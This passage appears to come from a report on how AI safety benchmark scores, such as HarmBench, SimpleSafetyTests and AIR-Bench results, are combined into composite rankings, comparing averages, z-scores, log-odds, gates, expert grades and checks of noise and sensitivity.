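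Floors and ceilings affect ratios very differently. The Future of Life Institute reports results from May 2026 on the six tests of the Risk Index, the Center for AI Safety's composite score. One test measures how often a model refuses hazardous virology questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is safer, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Large scored 0, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Max scored 0.5, and GLM 5.1 scored 1.6. This is a floor effect, since five of the eight models refused almost none of the questions.

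If the evaluator took the geometric mean of the six tests, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's virology score from 0.5 to 1.6 would lift its total from 22.6 to 27.4. The plain average would rise by 0.2 points. A gain of the same size from 98.4 to 99.5 would multiply the geometric mean by only 1.002. A zero on one test would give DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Large a total of exactly zero, whatever they scored on the other five. The geometric mean behaves much like a plain average on a saturated test, but it magnifies tiny differences on a test near its floor, as standardising does.

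Lower scores are safer on the Risk Index, so a geometric mean of the original scores would reward a model for one very good result instead of penalizing it for a bad one. Grok 4.3 has a higher plain average risk than GPT-5.5 (47.1 against 42.3), but its geometric mean would be slightly lower (34.5 against 35.0) because it scored only 3.9 for harmful actions in text games. Reversing each score first, so that higher is safer, gives GPT-5.5 a geometric mean of 51 and Grok 4.3 a geometric mean of 44.

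Pal uses a geometric mean in a composite for the same twelve models, with four sub-scores:

- the share of wrapped harmful requests that succeeded
- the share of replies that were neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance
- the rise in successful requests between the plain and the wrapped version
- the gap between success rates for cybercrime and for chemical, biological and nuclear topics

Min-max scaling maps each sub-score to a range from 0 to 100, where 100 is the safest of the twelve models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best on every sub-score, gets a total of 100. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, gets 0.

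Min-max scaling works badly with multiplication because it gives the worst model on each sub-score a zero, which makes that model's total zero. If a different model had been the worst on each of the four sub-scores, four of the twelve models would have had a total of zero. In Pal's data, Qwen2.5-0.5B was the worst on at least three of them, so fewer models got a zero. But if it were removed from the cohort, Llama-3.2-1B would be the worst on those three, and its total would fall from about 20 to 0 without any change in its replies.

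The first and third sub-scores also have a correlation of 0.996, because few plain requests succeed and the rise is therefore almost equal to the success rate for wrapped requests. As a result, half of the nominal weight goes to practically one measurement. Pal points out these problems, labels the composite "descriptive only" and uses it to show each model's profile.

### Grades from expert reviewers

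An evaluator can ask experts to judge safety instead of using a formula. For the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, seven reviewers studied evidence on nine companies, organised into 37 indicators and six domains. They gave each company a letter grade in the domains they covered, using written descriptions of the grades. In the domain for current harms, an A means no meaningful safety failures and an F means widespread failures with serious harms uncontrolled.

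Because the standards are absolute, a company's grade doesn't depend on the other companies in the cohort, and small gaps between companies aren't magnified. The index also sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so a reviewer can treat one bad result as decisive, whatever the other scores. This may explain why xAI received an F for current harms and Google DeepMind a C, even though xAI's Grok 4.3 tied with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro on three of the domain's four sets of benchmark results and did better on the fourth. Reviewers criticised xAI over the reported mass generation of child sexual abuse material. The domain also covers matters such as watermarking and privacy, so these reports may not account for the whole difference.

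The drawback is that the weights become an unstated part of the reviewers' judgement. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody outside it can work out how much a benchmark counted or whether two reviewers applied the same standard. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use discretion and keeping the grades consistent.

The overall score also allows compensation between domains, because it is the plain average of the six domain scores. Anthropic has the highest overall grade, C+, despite a D+ for existential safety, the domain that covers extreme risks from future AI systems. Six of the nine companies got an F in that domain, and none did better than D+. When the published letter grades are converted to points, the domain accounts for about 11% of the variance in the overall scores, although its nominal weight is a sixth. If the institute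 required at least a C in every domain, no company would qualify; if it required at least a D, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would.

### A profile without a total

The last option is to publish the score on every criterion and no total. Readers can then see a failure even when the other results are good, and the scores need no weights, pass mark or common scale. This also suits readers with different needs, since a school and a biology laboratory may reasonably care about different tests.

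Without weights, a reader can say for certain that one model is better than another only if it scores at least as well on every test and higher on at least one. This is true of 5 of the 15 pairs among the six models from November 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads Grok-4 by 0.52 on HarmBench and by 0.08 on SimpleSafetyTests, but readers can't tell from the profile alone which is safer, because Grok-4 leads by 0.01 on XSTest. Small differences on saturated tests, which may be due to chance, can therefore prevent a comparison that most people would find easy. Printing margins of error beside the scores would let readers ignore such differences.

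Readers who must choose will form their own total. Many will probably average the columns, which brings back the unequal effective weights of the plain average, or look mainly at the column where the scores differ most, which is HarmBench for these six models. Journalists and buyers can also publish totals from the profile, using weights that its makers never approved. A gate fits more easily into a profile than a weight does, because the makers can mark every score below a stated minimum and leave the remaining trade-offs to the reader.

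## What the disagreement turns on

People can agree on every score and still disagree about what to do with a saturated test. They may want the composite for different purposes. They may also disagree about whether a better test would separate the models, how much of the remaining spread is noise, and how much harm rare failures do.

### What the score is for

A buyer choosing a model, a regulator setting a minimum and a researcher measuring progress would each treat SimpleSafetyTests differently. Five of the six models from November 2025 scored at least 0.97 on it.

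The buyer can almost ignore SimpleSafetyTests, because the plain average puts the six models in the same order without it. That supports the view that a saturated test should count for less, although a buyer might also want to replace it with a harder one.

For the regulator, the same test may be the most important of the five, because it covers the most plainly dangerous requests. A model that fails it should stand out, which favours using the test as a gate. But a perfect score on 100 prompts can't rule out a true failure rate of 3%, so the regulator needs many more prompts of the same difficulty, since harder ones would measure something else.

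The researcher needs a scale that stays fixed from year to year. Suppose every model halves its failure rate on SimpleSafetyTests. The z-scores don't change, because they are relative to the cohort. If the composite is a plain average, the mean composite score rises by only 0.002. On a log-odds scale, each model with a few failures gains about 0.7, whether it started at 92% or 99%.

| Purpose | Job of the saturated test | Treatment that fits |
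|---|---|---|
| Rank today's models | Separate the models | Low effective weight, or a harder replacement |
| Certify a minimum | Catch any model that fails | A gate, with many more prompts of the same difficulty |
| Track progress | Show equal improvements equally each year | A fixed scale such as log-odds, with old and new tests linked |

The view that every criterion should keep its declared influence also concerns ranking. It matters most when the score's makers have told readers that each test accounts for a fifth of the ranking.

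Experiments can't show which purpose is right, but publishers can settle the question for their own composites by stating the purpose beside the score. A publisher whose composite serves two purposes may need to report a separate score for each.

### Whether the models or the tests have reached their limit

If models really refuse almost every dangerous request, a refusal test can safely count for less. But if the test contains only requests that any recent model would refuse, its makers should replace it.

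AIR-Bench covers a much wider range of risks than SimpleSafetyTests. The Future of Life Institute collected AIR-Bench scores for the same six models in November 2025.

| Model | SimpleSafetyTests | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Grok-4 | 0.92 | 0.40 |

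DeepSeek R1 scores within 0.02 of perfect on SimpleSafetyTests but gets less than half the marks on AIR-Bench. A model can therefore refuse nearly all blunt requests without reliably refusing harmful requests in general.

The comparison doesn't isolate difficulty, because a low AIR-Bench score may partly reflect a broader definition of harm. The benchmark's categories come from regulations and company policies, so a model can lose marks for replies that its own developer considers acceptable.

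Replacing SimpleSafetyTests with AIR-Bench would widen the gap between the first and last models' plain averages from 0.144 to 0.234 but leave the models' order unchanged. It would also add little new information about these six models, because their AIR-Bench scores correlate at 0.98 with their HarmBench scores.

*Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025), a study from the evaluation company Aymara, found a ceiling and a floor in the same set of tests. It tested the models in ten areas of safety, with 25 prompts in each before quality checks removed some. The average score was 95.7% for misinformation, and 12 models had perfect scores. The average was 24.3% for privacy and impersonation, and the best model scored 45.5%.

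Scores were most spread out in areas where the average was neither very high nor very low. Sexually explicit content averaged 60.0%, with a standard deviation of 24.9 points. The standard deviation was 6.7 points for misinformation and 11.4 for privacy and impersonation. If the ten areas were uncorrelated and had equal nominal weights, sexually explicit content would have an effective weight of 24%, privacy and impersonation 5%, and misinformation less than 2%.

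Neither the highest nor the lowest scores clearly show the limit of what models can do. The misinformation scores rest on only 22 prompts, and a model could pass all of them with a true failure rate of up to 13%. The low impersonation scores could reflect disagreement about the rules rather than an inability to follow them. Aymara's policy forbids imitating real people without their consent, but Contreras suggests that developers may see imitation of public figures as creative or satirical.

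The format of a test can also create or remove a ceiling. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks. Turning BBQ's multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones raised scores by 4.8 percentage points on average, but the two formats were scored differently, so the change may not reflect any difference in bias. Reading the last answer in each reply instead of the first raised Llama 4's BBQ accuracy from 76.7% to 93.0%. This makes it more plausible that formatting explains some of the low BBQ scores in the May 2026 HELM Safety results.

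An evaluator could settle the question for one kind of request by testing the same requests plain, reworded, inside a jailbreak, and spread over a long conversation. If scores stay near 100% throughout, the models probably meet the criterion in full. If the models' scores fall and spread apart, the plain test was too easy. The fall in scores from plain to adversarial HarmBench suggests that the plain test was too easy, but those models date from 2024.

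### Whether the remaining differences are real

Restoring a saturated test's influence on the composite score makes sense only if the remaining differences in test scores reflect real differences between the models. Repeating the evaluation is the most direct way to check, because a real difference should usually reappear.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and temperature, which affect the randomness of a reply. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts did not get the same verdict every time. Even at temperature zero, which should remove most of the randomness, the figure was 5% to 12%, partly because of errors by the judge.

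The unstable prompts were mostly borderline ones. In a closer look at Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen classed 89% of copyright prompts as unstable but none of the 15 self-harm prompts. Scores on SimpleSafetyTests, which consists of blunt requests, may therefore be steadier than the overall figures suggest. Changes on individual prompts can also cancel out across a test, and Larsen did not measure how often the models' ranking changed.

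*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) ran the same four saved models twice on 200 prompts, and a comparison between two of them reversed. In the first run, a model trained with the reinforcement-learning method GRPO gave 20 unsafe replies and the baseline gave 14. In the second run, the GRPO model's unsafe rate was 5.5 percentage points lower than the baseline's. The first gap was only about one standard error, so the reversal is not very surprising. When the same replies were judged repeatedly, the verdicts were unanimous in 98.7% of cases, which suggests that the change came mainly from the new replies.

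*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) also found that a single model's results varied across five runs of a refusal benchmark, enough that a lucky or unlucky run could change a researcher's interpretation.

Judging the same replies again usually adds less noise. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for models that handle images and text, scored identical replies three times and found that the variation was small compared with the gaps between models. But in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), one judge model changed 0.13% of its verdicts on a general benchmark, while another changed between 5% and 10%. On the general leaderboards in that study, between two and seven of the nine gaps between neighbouring places were too small to be statistically clear. The cause was the limited number of prompts, so a perfectly consistent judge would not have solved this.

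Changing the judge's instructions has a larger effect. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful replies ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on how the instructions were worded, although the replies were the same. The average rank correlation between two wordings was 0.89, which means that roughly one pair of models in 18 switched order. When the judge model changed as well, the correlation fell to 0.74, and about one pair in eight switched order.

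Most of the reversals involved models with similar scores, so they are probably more likely on saturated tests, where scores are close together. The problem may also be worse for subjective criteria, since *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were less reliable on them.

The choice of statistical test can also make a real difference look like noise. Contreras found no significant difference between any two of the 20 models, even though the best averaged 86.2% and the worst 52.4%. The test treated each model's ten area scores as ten repeated measurements, so the huge differences between areas counted as random error. The published statistics are enough to remove those differences:

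- With the differences between areas left in, two models must be about 41 points apart for the gap to be significant.
- With those differences removed, about 21 points is enough.

The 34-point gap between the best and worst models is probably real, but the top six models, which are within about three points of one another, remain indistinguishable.

More prompts would reduce sampling error, but the ranking could still depend on which benchmarks the composite includes. Gringras estimated how well models' average safety scores would generalise to other benchmarks and other ways of deploying the models, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the differences between models would fully carry over. The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. Leaving out a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, raised it to 0.58. With only five models in the calculation,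 the estimate is too imprecise to establish whether the composite is nearly useless or quite reliable.

Studies of repeated runs rarely report how often a whole safety ranking changes. An evaluator could measure this for a given composite by running all the models several times, with new replies and more than one judge, and counting how often models swap places. If the order on a saturated test keeps changing, restoring the test's influence would mainly add noise.

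### Whether rare failures matter

Raising a model's refusal rate from 99% to 99.9% cuts the number of failures across a million harmful requests from 10,000 to 1,000, but adds only 0.0018 to a plain average in which the test has a weight of 20%. People who favour gates or log-odds see that as a serious omission, while supporters of a plain average want every failure to count the same.

A failure count from a short test is much less certain than it looks. One failure in 100 prompts is consistent with a failure rate of about 2,000 to 54,000 per million, so a test like SimpleSafetyTests can't show which of two models with counts that low is safer.

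The count also depends on what an evaluator calls a failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave each model 90 prompts based on AIR-Bench and repeated each prompt 100 times. The table shows the results for two small models, converted to failures per million requests.

| What counts as a failure | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3N E4B |
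|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 12,600 | 53,600 |
| Harmful replies and other failures to refuse | 17,200 | 195,000 |
| All of these, plus gibberish | 78,200 | 195,000 |

Gemma fails more often under every definition, but the ratio of the two models' failure rates ranges from 2.5 to 11. An evaluator concerned with harm would probably leave gibberish out of the failure count, while a company worried about reliability might include it.

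None of these counts reflects how severe the failures are. Suppose people make 990,000 requests for copyrighted text and 10,000 for help with weapons. Model A complies with 1% of the copyright requests and none of the weapons requests, so it fails 9,900 times. Model B complies with 0.5% of the copyright requests and 5% of the weapons requests, so it fails 5,450 times. Model B has fewer failures, but most people would probably consider model A safer because 500 of model B's failures involve weapons.

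Requests in real use also differ from test prompts. If a model always fails one prompt in a 100-prompt test and passes the rest, its failure rate on the test is 1%. If requests like that prompt make up 10% of harmful requests in practice, the model will fail 100,000 times per million harmful requests. If they make up 0.01%, it will fail 100 times. Real users may also reword a request or try again after a refusal.

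A better estimate would multiply three quantities for each kind of request and add up the results:

- expected harm = number of requests × failure rate × harm per failure

Safety tests estimate only the failure rate. The companies that run the models can best count the requests, and they could publish each category's rough share without revealing individual conversations. The harm per failure will remain partly a matter of judgement. If the most serious requests are common or easy to retry, the case for a strict gate is much stronger.

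### Six models under five methods

The choice of method affects the order of the six HELM Safety models less than the arguments might suggest. The table shows five methods applied to the Future of Life Institute's scores from November 2025. The two z-score columns are sums over the five tests, and the other columns are means. In the last column, a model must score at least 0.95 on SimpleSafetyTests, and models that pass are ranked by their average on the other four tests.

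| Model | Plain average | Z-scores | Shrunken z-scores | Adjusted log-odds | Gate, then average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.982 | 3.69 | 3.36 | 4.12 | 0.978 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.970 | 2.90 | 2.94 | 3.87 | 0.963 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.914 | 2.88 | 2.15 | 3.84 | 0.900 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.906 | −0.86 | −1.03 | 2.95 | 0.885 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.866 | −3.13 | −2.48 | 2.62 | 0.838 |
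| Grok-4 | 0.838 | −5.49 | −4.94 | 2.27 | Fails |

The shrunken z-scores use reliabilities estimated from prompt counts, with BBQ treated as perfectly reliable. For AnthropicRedTeam, Stanford AIMS lists 995 prompts in a later version of the leaderboard, far fewer than at launch, and that count gives a reliability of 0.92. The log-odds use the same prompt counts.

All five columns and the models' AIR-Bench scores put the models in the same order, but the distances between models vary widely across the columns. Claude's lead over Gemini is 39% of the distance from first to last in the plain average, 10% with shrunken z-scores, 1.4% with log-odds and 0.2% with ordinary z-scores.

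Gemini's rank is the least certain. Its log-odds depend heavily on its score of 1.00 on AnthropicRedTeam, which counts as perfect in the table. If Gemini had passed all 38,961 of the original prompts, its average would rise to 4.58 and it would rank first. If its score were 0.995, rounded up, its average would be 3.36 and it would be clearly third. A stricter gate of 0.98 would exclude it. Weights that give all five tests equal influence would put it first.

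Grok-4's place is the most secure, because the model is last or excluded in every column. GPT-5 and Claude hold the top two places throughout the table, but how secure their lead over Gemini looks depends on the method.

### Checks that publishers could print

A publisher can show how much a ranking depends on such choices by printing each test's effective weight and reliability beside the ranking. Leaving out each test in turn shows whether the result depends on any single test. The table gives these checks for the same six models.

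| Test | Effective weight | Reliability | First place without this test, plain average | First place without this test, z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 82% | 0.99 | GPT-5 and Claude tie | Gemini |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 9% | 0.76 | GPT-5 | Gemini |
| BBQ | 5% | About 1 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 4% | 0.92 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 |
| XSTest | 0.5% | 0.62 | GPT-5 | Claude |

With the plain average, leaving out any one test produces at most a tie for first place. Z-scores spread influence more evenly across the tests, but leaving out one test changes the leader in three of the five cases. Making effective weights more even therefore doesn't guarantee a stable ranking.

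Rank intervals show which ranks are uncertain. One simple method is to compare every pair of models and count a gap as clear if it is more than two standard errors. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models clearly ahead of it, and its worst is six minus the number clearly behind it.

| Model | Rank interval, plain average | Rank interval, z-scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 1–3 |
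| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3–4 | 1–3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3–4 | 4–5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5 | 4–6 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 5–6 |

The plain average and z-scores rank the models in the same order, but only one pair's order is uncertain under the plain average, while every rank is uncertain under z-scores. These intervals cover only the error from the choice of prompts. Their calculation assumes that the models' errors are independent and that the cohort's means and standard deviations are fixed.

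Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment of composite indicators*, described a broader check for country rankings. Applied to a safety composite, it would have three steps:

- List the choices that reasonable people could make differently, such as the weights, the scaling method and the set of tests.
- Draw a random combination of these choices, calculate the ranking, and repeat this thousands of times.
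- Print the range of ranks for each model and estimate which choice causes most of the variation.

An evaluator can also draw a new sample of prompts each time, so that the range includes measurement error. The range still depends on which choices the evaluator allows. Allowing ordinary z-scores for saturated tests makes the range wider, for example, so the publisher needs to list the allowed choices.

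Most of these checks don't require new model runs. Evaluators can calculate rank intervals more accurately if they cancel the error that models share, which requires question-by-question results like those Stanford AIMS has released. Outsiders could therefore do much of this checking even if a composite's makers did not.
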